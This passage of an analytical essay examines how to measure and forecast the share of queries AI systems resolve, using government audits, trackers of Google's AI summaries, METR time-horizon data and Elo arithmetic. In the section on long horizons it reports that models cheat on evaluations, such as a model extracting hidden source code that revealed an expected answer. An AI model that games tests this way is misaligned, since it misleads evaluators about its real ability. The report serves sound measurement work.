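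The auditors still concluded that the published metrics were accurate, and the Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) presented this as a vindication. But Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) describes critics who objected that the choice of metrics was misleading. The audit doesn't answer that objection, because the auditors recalculated the metrics using the agency's own definitions.

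The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has similar problems with chats that its employees answer. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that staff used the same code, "resolved or deflected", for taxpayers they had helped and those they had referred to another department. The IRS also left out people who gave up before reaching an employee. By the auditors' figures, which they consider unreliable, the resolved share was 58% without those people and 46% with them.

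The same auditors checked the agency's chatbot, which gives prewritten answers and doesn't use generative AI. They typed in 53 search terms, and for 44 of them the bot either didn't recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. Few operators publish a check like this.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office that represents taxpayers within the IRS, asked the agency in *MSP #3* to measure whether its bots resolve people's issues. The IRS replied that it already surveys users. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that 80% of taxpayers in those surveys found the chatbots unhelpful.

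### When a loose measure can show a trend

There is a good case for loose measures. Recording whether a person joined a chat costs almost nothing, and software applies the same rule to every chat, every month. Human reviewers are expensive and sometimes disagree. A forecaster who mainly cares how fast the share is growing might accept a figure that is always too high, just as a bathroom scale that adds 5% can still show whether someone is gaining weight.

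The scale has to stay wrong by the same proportion, however. The relationship is

solved share = reported share × (1 − false-closure rate)

where the false-closure rate is the fraction of reported resolutions that didn't solve the problem. In the example month, the reported share is 60% and the false-closure rate is 32%, so the solved share is 41%. If the reported share rises to 66% and the false-closure rate stays the same, the solved share rises to 45%. Both have grown by 10%, so the loose measure gives the right relative growth.

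But if the false-closure rate rises from 32% to 38%, the solved share is still 41%, so there has been no real gain. The loose measure can also fail to show progress. If the reported share stays at 60% while the false-closure rate falls to 20%, the solved share rises to 48%.

The false-closure rate can change for many reasons. It could rise when a company sends harder queries to its AI or makes employees more difficult to reach, or when customers learn that complaining to a bot is pointless. Better models should give fewer wrong answers, but the wrong answers they still give may be more convincing.

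The definition can also change, as when Intercom revised what counts as involvement. At Social Security, the number of calls that automation handled rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million in one year. The auditors credit a new phone platform, including a chatbot that answers 74 common questions, and much of the growth is probably real. But the platform counted some calls more than once for part of that year, and the auditors didn't check the earlier figure, so the nearly tenfold rise is not a reliable growth rate.

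Even a constant false-closure rate distorts forecasts based on the odds. Suppose this service's reported share rises from 60% to 90% while its false-closure rate stays at 32%. The reported odds grow sixfold, from 1.5 to 9. But the share of queries the AI solves rises from 41% to about 62%, so the odds of solving a query slightly more than double. When the reported share reaches 98%, the AI will be solving 67% of queries.

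A company can keep counting the chats its AI closes and correct that count with a small sample. If reviewers check a random 400 of the 6,000 chats the AI closed, they can estimate the false-closure rate to within about 5 percentage points. At five minutes a chat, that takes about 33 hours. To find out whether the problems went away, they would also have to contact the customers or look for later phone calls. A sample this size is too small to detect a monthly change of one or two points, but it would probably reveal a rise from 32% to 50%.

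## What counts as a query, and how the total changes

Even when a company knows which queries its AI really resolved, it needs the total number of queries to calculate the AI's share. That total depends on what the company counts as one query, and it can grow quickly once people have an AI to ask.

### Messages, conversations, tasks, users and tokens

Suppose 50 employees contact their company's IT help desk in one day. Together they have 80 conversations with an AI system, and 20 of the employees each have one conversation with support staff. In each AI conversation, the system solves one problem, the employee sends two messages, and the exchange uses about 500 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Each staff conversation covers two problems, takes ten messages and would come to about 4,000 tokens.

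| Unit | AI | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Task (one problem to solve) | 80 | 120 | 67% |
| User who never needed staff | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Message from an employee | 160 | 360 | 44% |
| Token | 40,000 | 120,000 | 33% |

If 15 of the 20 employees who needed staff also tried the AI, the company could also say that 90% of users used AI that day.

The best unit for counting queries depends on the purpose. Someone budgeting for computing power needs to count tokens, while someone planning staff needs to count tasks, preferably weighted by working time. Messages are a poor unit for a long projection because the number of messages per task changes when the product does. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reports in the June edition of its Economic Index that the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth.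 In Claude Code, where the model works more independently, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt. At these medians, a writer who moves ten posts from chat to Claude Code sends 10 messages instead of 130. Counting messages would make the AI seem to be doing far less, even though it is doing more of the work by itself.

Counting tasks automatically can cause the opposite error. Claude Code splits a coding job into many smaller requests to the model, and Anthropic (2026) explains in the March edition that it labels these requests as distinct tasks in its data. One instruction from a programmer can therefore add many tasks to the total.

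Counting by tokens gives most of the weight to large jobs. Among work conversations, a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, while building an app uses more than three times as many, so one app counts for about as much as 15 explanations.

The choice of unit also affects the measured growth rate. ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled over a similar period, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). Epoch suggests people moved from the website to the phone app, which the traffic figures exclude.

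Estimates of how much people use AI to look things up depend partly on whether they count people or messages. In Epoch's poll of US adults, 58% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it to find information. The economist David Deming, who co-wrote a study of ChatGPT use, reports in the newsletter forklightning that 21.3% of messages to ChatGPT seek information. The two figures cover different groups of users, but they would differ even for the same group, because someone who looks up one fact and then spends an hour editing a letter counts fully in the poll but adds little to the share of messages that seek information.

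The widest range of figures comes from a single dataset. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, classified about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April. Work accounted for 14% of conversational use. But they found some AI use in 68% of occupations, which employ 88% of US workers, and in activities that fill 98% of Americans' waking hours. In the median occupation with any AI use, people used it for 21% of the tasks.

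None of these percentages measures the share of queries that AI handles. An occupation counts towards the 88% if even a small part of its work appears in the data, and Iscenko and colleagues warn that a completed conversation doesn't guarantee that the user achieved anything. In non-routine cognitive work, such as creative design, users tried to automate a task from start to finish in fewer than 10% of the conversations.

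### Questions inside Anthropic

The 2025 essay *Horses*, by Anthropic researcher Andy Jones, describes one of the clearest examples of a changing total. Jones and other long-serving colleagues used to answer about 4,000 technical questions a month from new hires. Then Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones and the others were receiving 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month.

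Conffab's *Horses* (2025) describes Jones's graph of the number of questions that people and Claude answered from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The number for people falls gradually, while Claude's climbs steeply from October 2024 and overtakes it by early 2025. Jones compares this with engines, which improved steadily for two centuries but replaced most American horses within a few decades.

In this account, the number of questions people answered each month fell from 4,000 to about 800, a drop equal to 80% of the old total. Claude answered 30,000, or 97.4% of the new total of 30,800, which was 7.7 times the old one.

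The second share is almost exactly the 98% that Calacanis forecast, and it took only months to reach. Someone who knew only that figure might expect the work left to people to have fallen by 97% too. It fell by 80%, because

queries left to people = total queries × unresolved share

and the total had grown nearly eightfold. If it had stayed at 4,000, an unresolved share of 2.6% would have left people with about 100 questions a month instead of 800.

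At most 3,200 of Claude's 30,000 answers replaced answers from colleagues. At least 26,800, or nearly nine in ten, answered questions that Jones's group hadn't been getting. New hires might previously have searched the company's documents, worked the answer out or gone without.

The 80% is uncertain because it assumes people would still have received 4,000 questions a month without Claude. If faster hiring would have doubled that number, Claude displaced 90% of the questions. If better documentation would have halved it, Claude displaced 60%.

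A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, in a discussion carried by frontpage, objected that the graph looks like one of an internal wiki feature gaining users and doesn't measure the quality of the answers. This is a fair criticism of the 30,000 figure, because an AI that is always available and never gets impatient will attract questions even if many of its answers are mediocre. A new hire who rephrases a question three times may also add three to the count.

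The fall in questions to colleagues is better evidence that Claude's answers were good. New hires could still ask a person, and would have had reason to if the answers were often unhelpful. The fall isn't proof, because some people will accept a worse answer to avoid bothering a busy colleague.

### Last year's queries and this year's

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem. If beef gets expensive and people switch to chicken, their grocery bills reflect both the new prices and the new choices. To isolate the change in prices, statisticians calculate what last year's purchases would cost today.

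A forecaster can do the same with queries. The share on a fixed basket is the percentage of last year's queries that today's AI would handle. The share on the current basket is the percentage of this year's queries that it does handle. At Anthropic, the fixed-basket share was roughly 80% and the current-basket share was roughly 97%.

The two can even move in opposite directions. In the next table, a service starts with 600 easy queries and 400 hard ones, and its AI handles 90% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones. The second row adds 2,000 easy queries and leaves the AI unchanged. The third row instead adds 1,000 hard queries to the starting mix and improves the AI, which now handles 95% of the easy queries and 40% of the hard ones.

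| | Easy | Hard | Share of last year's basket | Share of current basket | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 600 | 400 | 60% | 60% | 400 |
| More easy queries, same AI | 2,600 | 400 | 60% | 80% | 600 |
| More hard queries, better AI | 600 | 1,400 | 73% | 56.5% | 870 |

In the second row, the share handled rises by 20 percentage points without any improvement in the AI, yet people have 50% more work because the AI also fails on a tenth of the new queries. In the third row, the AI gets better at every kind of query, but its share falls by 3.5 points because the improvement adds 13 points and the harder mix removes 16.5.

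There are good reasons to expect both kinds of growth. Asking a colleague interrupts them and may mean waiting for an answer, so people save it for questions that seem worth the trouble. When an answer takes seconds and bothers nobody, they also ask things they could have looked up in two minutes, and many of these are easy.

But a low price also leads people to request work that was once too expensive. Few employees would ask a colleague to read 300 old complaints and look for a pattern, though they might ask an AI. Users may also try a harder version of a task once they see the system handle a simple one.

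Search offers some evidence that people ask more when answers are easier to get. Google says people search over 10% more for the types of query that show its AI summaries, according to SQ Magazine. That would raise the share of searches with a summary only slightly. If those types were 20 of every 100 searches, a 10% rise would make them 22 of 102, or 21.6%.

Chatbots, too, seem to have added more queries than they have taken from search. Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search* reports that visits to generative AI sites grew 70% in a year, yet 95% of ChatGPT users also used Google in May 2026, the same percentage as in September 2025. ChatGPT users have therefore not left Google en masse, but they could still be gradually moving queries away from it. As Similarweb acknowledges, someone who sends half their former searches to ChatGPT still counts as a user of both.

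A fixed basket of queries goes out of date, just as an old price index might still include typewriters. New hires in 2027 will ask about software that didn't exist in 2025. Statisticians regularly replace the basket in a price index and link the old and new results, and a company could do the same by saving a random sample of queries each year. To plan staffing, it would also need to forecast the total number of queries.

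### How the mix shifted at Claude and ChatGPT

The mix of uses can change noticeably within months. Anthropic compared a million conversations from February 2026, split between its chat service and its developer interface, with data from November 2025. In the chat service, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of conversations, down from 24%.

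The average chat also became slightly simpler. Anthropic estimates that the education needed to understand a user's prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and that the time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes. The average US wage for the kind of work involved fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, mostly because users asked more simple factual questions, such as sports results, and moved their coding elsewhere.

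Anthropic offers several explanations, which affect a forecast differently. New sign-ups brought more casual users, which is new demand. Some students were on winter break, which is seasonal. Programmers were also moving from the chat service to Claude Code, so hard queries were shifting from one service to another. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% in the chat service and risen by 14% in the developer interface. Someone who looked only at the chats would conclude that people were asking Claude easier questions, even if every programmer was still asking the same ones.

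The same report finds that longer-standing users bring harder tasks. The education needed to understand a prompt rises by almost a year for each year since the user signed up. People who joined a year earlier devote 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. Those with at least six months' experience also succeed more often, by about 4 percentage points after Anthropic adjusts for the task, the model and the country, although Claude itself judges success.

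The data compare different people at one moment, so we can't conclude from them that people bring harder queries as they learn. Early users may have been more technical from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Following the same users over time would separate these explanations.

UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises research finding that the non-work share of ChatGPT messages rose from 53% in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later. The researchers attribute the shift mainly to changes within each generation of users, and less to the arrival of new users. Non-work queries aren't necessarily easier, since a question about a medical result can be harder than a request to shorten an email.

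The mix of queries also changes with the day of the week and the time of year. In the June edition, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A company that compares one week in April with one in May could mistake the effect of the tax season ending for an improvement in its AI.

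### AI summaries in Google searches

Only the company that receives the queries has the full list, so outside researchers have to choose a sample. The best-documented example is the share of Google searches that show an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the usual links. Several firms that sell search-tracking tools publish estimates of this share, and their estimates differ severalfold.

| Tracker | What it follows | November 2025 |
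|---|---|---|
| Semrush | More than 10 million keywords | 15.7% |
| Serpstat | Its keyword research data | 27.5% |
| BrightEdge | Keywords from nine industries | About 45% |
| Advanced Web Ranking | 8,000 keywords, 500 from each of 16 industries | 60.3% |

The figures come from Semrush (2025), Serpstat (2025), BrightEdge's *AI Overviews at the One-Year Mark* and, for the last row, Xponent21's *Google AI Overviews Clear 60%* (2025). Advanced Web Ranking's *AI Overview Study for 8,000 Keywords in Google Search* (2024) explains how the 8,000-keyword list was built. Figures can differ even within one firm, as Serpstat gets up to 32% from another of its datasets.

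All four count keywords, the phrases people type. EMARKETER's *AI Overview (AIO) Presence Rate (US, UK)* (2025) notes that a share of keywords only approximates a share of searches. A simple keyword list counts each phrase once, whether it is the name of a social network that millions of people type every day or a ten-word question that a few people ask in a month.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used real searches instead. Pew took 68,879 Google searches from the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults, reran them in April, and found an AI summary on 18%. For March, seoClarity reported summaries on 10% of its US desktop keywords, and BrightEdge reported about 33%.

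Pew's data also help explain the disagreement. Summaries appeared on 8% of searches with one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more. On the same day and with the same search engine, a list made up of nine such short searches for every long one would have summaries on 12.5% of searches, while a list with equal numbers of each would have them on 30.5%.

Rates also vary by subject. In Semrush's November data, summaries appeared on 26% of science keywords but on fewer than 3% of those about property or shopping. Peec's *How often Google AI Overviews appears* reports a much higher rate of 86.7% for April 2026, up from 56.9% a year earlier. Peec says its 500,000 prompts lean towards business purchases and leave out searches that just name a company to reach its website.

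Google rejected Pew's study, saying it used a "skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic", PPC Land reported. A panel of 900 people could well be unrepresentative, and only Google can count every search. But a sample of people's real searches is still a better starting point than a list of keywords chosen for marketing.

The trackers also disagree on the trend. Between July and November 2025, Semrush's figure fell from 24.6% to 15.7%, while BrightEdge's rose from about 44% to 45%. A forecaster relying on Semrush would have concluded that summaries were becoming less common, and one relying on BrightEdge that they had levelled off.

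By mid-2026 all the available trackers showed AI Overviews on a higher share of Google searches, though their figures still differed widely. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives about 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush in July. Xponent21's *Google AI Overviews Surpass 70% of Searches* (2026) gives 70.5% for personalised results and 56.4% for non-personalised ones on Advanced Web Ranking's list.

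It is unclear how much Similarweb's figure has grown. Similarweb's article says that summaries appeared in more than 40% of US searches, up from "roughly a third" a year earlier, while Drecksler (2026) cites Similarweb's report for a rise from 15% to 43%. The odds of seeing a summary grew by about half according to the first account and more than quadrupled according to the second.

A fixed keyword list misses changes in how people search, such as the increase in average Google query length that Drecksler also reports. Because long queries trigger more summaries, this increase would raise the share of real searches that show one even if Google changed nothing.

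Xponent21, a marketing agency, uses Advanced Web Ranking's series to predict that AI answers will fully replace traditional search by 2027. It says that the pace has held, but by its own figures the share's growth nearly halved, from about 2.4 percentage points a month between August 2024 and November 2025 to about 1.3 a month from then until July 2026. Even if the share kept rising at the later rate, it wouldn't reach 100% until mid-2028.

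A summary on every page also would not mean that AI handled every search. In Pew's data, users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may have answered their questions, but people who see summaries also tend to ask different questions. When Semrush followed the same keywords before and after summaries appeared, the share of searches that ended without a click fell slightly, from 33.8% to 31.5%.

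The share also depends on decisions by Google that have little to do with what its AI can do. Before the US launch in May 2024, when the summaries were an experiment that users had to switch on, one study found them on 84% of queries. Google then showed them less often while it added safeguards against wrong answers, and by 1 July Advanced Web Ranking found them on only 12% of its keywords. The two studies used different queries and kinds of account, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In April 2026, Peec found no summaries in France, compared with 76% of searches across the EU. Google's models can write French, so the summaries were probably missing because Google didn't offer them there, which it could change quickly.

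## The distribution of difficulty

Steady improvement in an AI system rarely produces a steady rise in the share of queries it handles, because the rise depends on how many queries lie just beyond what the system can already do. A system that improves from handling half-hour jobs to handling one-hour jobs will take on a much larger share if many queries take 40 minutes, but almost no more if most take five minutes or five days.

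To turn ability into a share, a forecaster sorts the queries by difficulty, multiplies the fraction at each difficulty by the system's chance of success there, and adds up the results:

share = sum over all difficulties of (fraction of queries at that difficulty) × (chance of success there)

For example, half the queries might be easy, 30% moderate and 20% hard, and the AI might succeed on 95%, 60% and 10% of them, respectively. It would then handle 47.5% + 18% + 2%, or 67.5%, of all queries, close to the two-thirds in Calacanis's forecast. If it became perfect on easy and moderate queries, its share would rise to 82% and stay there until it got better at hard ones.

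Strictly, this sum is the AI's coverage. It equals the share of queries the AI handles only if the company sends it every query, as the examples here assume.

### A system with a sharp limit

The simplest success curve is a step function, in which the AI completes every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. Forecasters often measure difficulty by the time a person would need. These times are usually skewed, with many short tasks and a few very long ones, and a common model for them is the lognormal distribution. In this model the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so each doubling of the time covers the same distance along the horizontal axis.

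Take a stream of queries with a median of 16 minutes and a standard deviation of three doublings. About two-thirds of the queries then take between 2 minutes and 128 minutes, and about one in 44 takes more than 17 hours. If the AI's limit is *h* minutes, then

share = Φ((log₂ h − 4) ÷ 3)

where Φ is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and 4 is the logarithm of 16 to base 2. An AI that can do everything up to about an hour (64 minutes, to keep the doublings whole) handles 75% of the queries.

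| Longest query the AI can do | Share of queries | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| 64 minutes | 75% | 8% |
| 2.1 hours | 84% | 14% |
| 4.3 hours | 91% | 23% |
| 8.5 hours | 95% | 34% |
| 17 hours | 98% | 47% |
| 34 hours | 99.0% | 60% |
| 68 hours | 99.6% | 72% |

The AI improves by the same factor in every row, but the first doubling adds 9 percentage points to its share of queries and the sixth adds 0.6, because fewer queries are left for it to take over. The fraction of remaining queries it takes over rises with each doubling, from 37% in the first step to 61% in the last.

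Ability that grows by 10% a month doubles about every seven months. In this stream, going from two-thirds of queries to 98% takes 4.9 doublings, or 35 months. That is much slower than Calacanis's forecast, even though this AI never fails at a query within its limit.

### Weighting queries by working time

The last column of the table covers the same system and queries, but weights each query by the time a person would spend on it. A thousand of these queries would take a person about 2,320 hours. The AI with a one-hour limit handles 748 of them, which would take a person about 15 minutes each, so it saves 183 hours. The other 252 average eight and a half hours, so people still do 92% of the work.

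Weighting queries by working time makes a query that takes twice as long count twice as much. For a lognormal distribution, this shifts the bell curve 6.2 doublings toward longer times and leaves its width unchanged. Half of all working time therefore goes to queries longer than about 20 hours, which are fewer than 2% of the total.

After six doublings, people have only four of the 1,000 queries left, but each takes about a month of full-time work. AI's share of queries and its share of the work also grow fastest at different times. While its share of queries rises from 95% to 99%, the share of work left to people falls from 66% to 40%. A company that tracked only the number of queries would think little was changing.

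These figures depend heavily on the few longest queries. With a standard deviation of two doublings instead of three, the AI with a one-hour limit would handle 84% of queries and 35% of the working time. Three doublings is probably too wide a spread for an ordinary help desk, where nobody would spend a month on one customer's question. It is more plausible for a stream that mixes quick questions with requests to build software.

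### How METR measures the time horizon

METR has published the best-known measurements of how an AI's success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

METR hires people with about five years' relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person affects less than they would the ordinary mean. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

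The AI then tries each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits its S-shaped curve to the AI's success rate against the logarithm of the time humans took.

A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate is still about half, so the estimated share of queries AI could take over is the same as if every task had even odds. But letting the AI try again would help little on the third that always fail.

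The trend over time depends on which models the forecaster includes:

| Models released | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 11% |
| Since 2023 | 129 days | 18% |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 27% |

The first and last rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The middle row appears in Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its 95% confidence interval as 104 to 158 days.

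METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The update is also relevant to the two-technology model of Ge and colleagues, in which reasoning grows fastest on 6 June 2026. METR's trend was still exponential five months after that date, though a slowdown could be too recent to see.

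The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the timings could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks affects the growth rate more than timing errors do. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

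### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR's January set has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The Decoder reports that only five tasks in the set take 16 hours or more, so a model's result on one or two of them can change its time horizon a lot. Adding more long tasks is expensive because it means paying several professionals to spend days on each one, and some of those people will fail.

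Models also cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it extracting hidden source code that revealed an expected answer. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a reliable measurement. Other models cheat too. Metavert reports that in another METR study, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

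This uncertainty barely affects forecasts of the share of queries AI could handle, but it greatly affects forecasts of the share of working time, which matter for planning how many people to employ. In the lognormal stream with a sharp limit, a reach of 11 hours covers 96% of queries and a reach of 270 hours covers 99.96%. Measured by working time, the same reaches cover 39% and 89%.

The November update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks help with the shortage of tasks at the top of the range, but the open-ended ones are harder to score.

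### What one doubling adds

METR's curve has no sharp limit. As the formula given earlier for equally hard queries shows, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (h ÷ t)^β, where *h* is the time horizon. Doubling the horizon replaces *h* with 2h:

(2h ÷ t)^β = 2^β × (h ÷ t)^β

So one doubling multiplies the odds of success by 2^β on every task, long or short, where β is the slope of the curve. The increase in the chance of success depends on β and the starting chance.

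| Chance before the doubling | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 16% | 31% |
| 50% | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| 90% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 97.3% |
| 98% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

For small improvements, the chance of success rises by roughly β × 0.69 × *p* × (1 − *p*) per doubling, where *p* is the current chance. The gain is largest when *p* is 50% and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. A steeper curve increases the gain per doubling near 50%.

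We can calculate the slope, β, of METR's curves from two published figures, the horizons at a 50% and an 80% chance of success (h₅₀ and h₈₀). At an 80% chance of success the odds are 4, so β = ln 4 ÷ ln(h₅₀ ÷ h₈₀). Metavert lists both horizons for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a horizon of 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80%, a ratio of six, so its β is about 0.77. Across the six models, β ranges from about 0.6 to 0.95. Researchers at MIT found a flatter slope in their own tests.

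Replacing the one-hour limit in the lognormal example with a gradual curve that has a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.8 lowers the share of queries the AI handles from 75% to 68%. Its failures on queries shorter than an hour outnumber its successes on longer ones. After three doublings, it handles 88% instead of 95%, and after six, 96% instead of 99.6%.

The less reliable AI needs 7.2 doublings from the starting point to reach 98%, while the AI with a sharp limit needs 4.2. At 129 days per doubling, that takes 31 months instead of 18. Both systems have the same horizon and growth rate, so the extra year is due entirely to unreliability.

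*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar formula for whole tests. A model's score is an S-shaped function of its capability minus the test's difficulty, and the slope reflects how widely the test's tasks vary in difficulty. As capability grows, scores climb faster on a test whose tasks are similarly difficult than on a more varied one. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 tests, and found that the best models' capability rose linearly, by about 0.55 units a year.

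On their scale, a gain of 0.55 units in capability corresponds to a time horizon 7.6 times as long, measured in human time. Equal gains in capability multiply the time horizon by the same factor, so the same models can show steady progress in capability and exponential progress in time horizon.

### Constant risk of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed a simple reason why AI fails more on longer tasks in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). A long task consists of many smaller ones, and failure at any of them ruins the whole. If the risk is the same for every minute of human working time, success falls the way a radioactive substance decays:

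chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

A task as long as the horizon has a 50% chance of success, one twice as long has a 25% chance, and one three times as long has a 12.5% chance. Engineers call this kind of risk a constant hazard. By the same multiplication, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time gets 20 steps in a row right only 36% of the time.

Under this model, doubling the horizon replaces the chance of success on a task with its square root. A 50% chance becomes 71%, and a 98% chance becomes 99%. On short tasks, where failure is already rare, each doubling roughly halves the failure rate.

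Ord found that the model fitted METR's early results well, but left open whether it applies to other kinds of tasks. Newer results fit it less well. A constant hazard implies that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but for the six AI models in Metavert's list it is four to ten times as long. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks don't fit a single constant hazard either, since that would give GPT-5 a chance of success near 50% on each task, and there would be few tasks on which it always succeeds or always fails.

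A modified version could still be right. Tasks of the same length may carry very different risks, and a mixture of safe and risky tasks produces a flatter overall curve than any single level of risk would. The assumption that one failure ruins the whole task is also too strict for many tasks. An AI that runs its code and sees an error can fix it, although it can't reverse a refund as easily.

The two curves diverge most at high reliability. For an AI with a 40-hour horizon, a constant hazard predicts 98% success on tasks of about 70 minutes, while METR's curve with β at 0.8 predicts 98% only on tasks shorter than 20 minutes. A 99% horizon might help settle which curve is right, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

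### Bounded and unbounded difficulty

A lognormal distribution of query lengths has no maximum, so an AI that can only handle queries up to some finite length never handles all of them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, examines the same issue for all human work. In that paper, AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task a person can.

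In one model, work consists of many small tasks of varying complexity, and machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that keeps rising. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, the threshold eventually passes it and automation is complete. If complexity has no upper limit, people always have some tasks left, although their share keeps shrinking.

Korinek and Suh's scenarios depend on whether the complexity of tasks is bounded. In the business-as-usual scenario it is unbounded, and automation never finishes. In two others it is bounded, and machines take over every task, in about 20 years in one and about five in the other. The model is mainly about wages, which collapse once automation is complete but can keep rising if automation is slow enough for investment to keep pace.

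The distribution of query difficulty determines which of the growth rules from Calacanis's forecast is most accurate. If a stream has equal numbers of queries in each of ten doublings of length, from one minute to a firm maximum of about 17 hours, an AI with a sharp limit gains exactly 10 percentage points each time that limit doubles. It goes from two-thirds of queries to 98% in 3.1 doublings.

In another stream, the number of queries that take longer than a given time might fall by 30% each time that time doubles, at every length. Each doubling of the AI's reach then resolves 30% of the remaining queries. This is the rule in which the unresolved share shrinks at a constant rate, and raising the resolved share from two-thirds to 98% takes 7.9 doublings.

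There is a practical argument that the time a query can take is bounded, at least in customer support, because a company will give up on a case or turn it into a project long before it has taken a year. The counterargument is that people ask for harder things when AI can do them. If longer requests keep arriving, the maximum rises as AI improves.

Even if query difficulty has a firm maximum, AI is only guaranteed to reach full completion if its frontier is a sharp limit, as in Korinek and Suh's model. With METR's gradual curve, an AI whose horizon is far beyond the longest query still fails occasionally. At a β of 0.8, each doubling of the horizon removes at most about 43% of the remaining failures, so the share of queries completed approaches 100% but never reaches it.

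### The chess comparison

In *Horses*, which also contains the data on questions at Anthropic, Andy Jones uses chess to argue that steady progress can suddenly bring machines level with people. Computer chess improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, Jones writes. A grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

Elo ratings allow a direct check, because the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A player who is *D* points stronger than an opponent has an expected score of

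1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D ÷ 400))

where a draw counts as half a win. An expected score of 10% corresponds to a rating 382 points below the opponent's, and 90% to a rating 382 points above. Going from one to the other takes about 760 points. At 50 points a year, that is 15 years, not ten. In ten years, a computer that started at 10% would reach only 66%.

A period of faster improvement may explain some of the difference. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the rating of the best program from 1984 to 2018 and found mostly regular progress, apart from a jump in 2008 about as large as a typical four years' gain. That jump falls within Jones's decade. If the rest of the decade followed the usual trend, computers gained roughly 650 to 700 points in total, close to what the change required.

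So the comparison is broadly sound, though the transition was somewhat slower than Jones describes unless the jump made up the time. Whether 15 years is sudden is partly subjective, and the middle part, from 25% to 75%, takes less than eight years.

Elo is a log-odds scale in different units, so a gain of 50 points a year raises the odds by a third every year, or about 2.4% a month. At that pace, going from two-thirds to 98% takes 11 years. The rate of improvement in chess is therefore too slow to explain the change at Anthropic, where Claude took over most of the questions within months.

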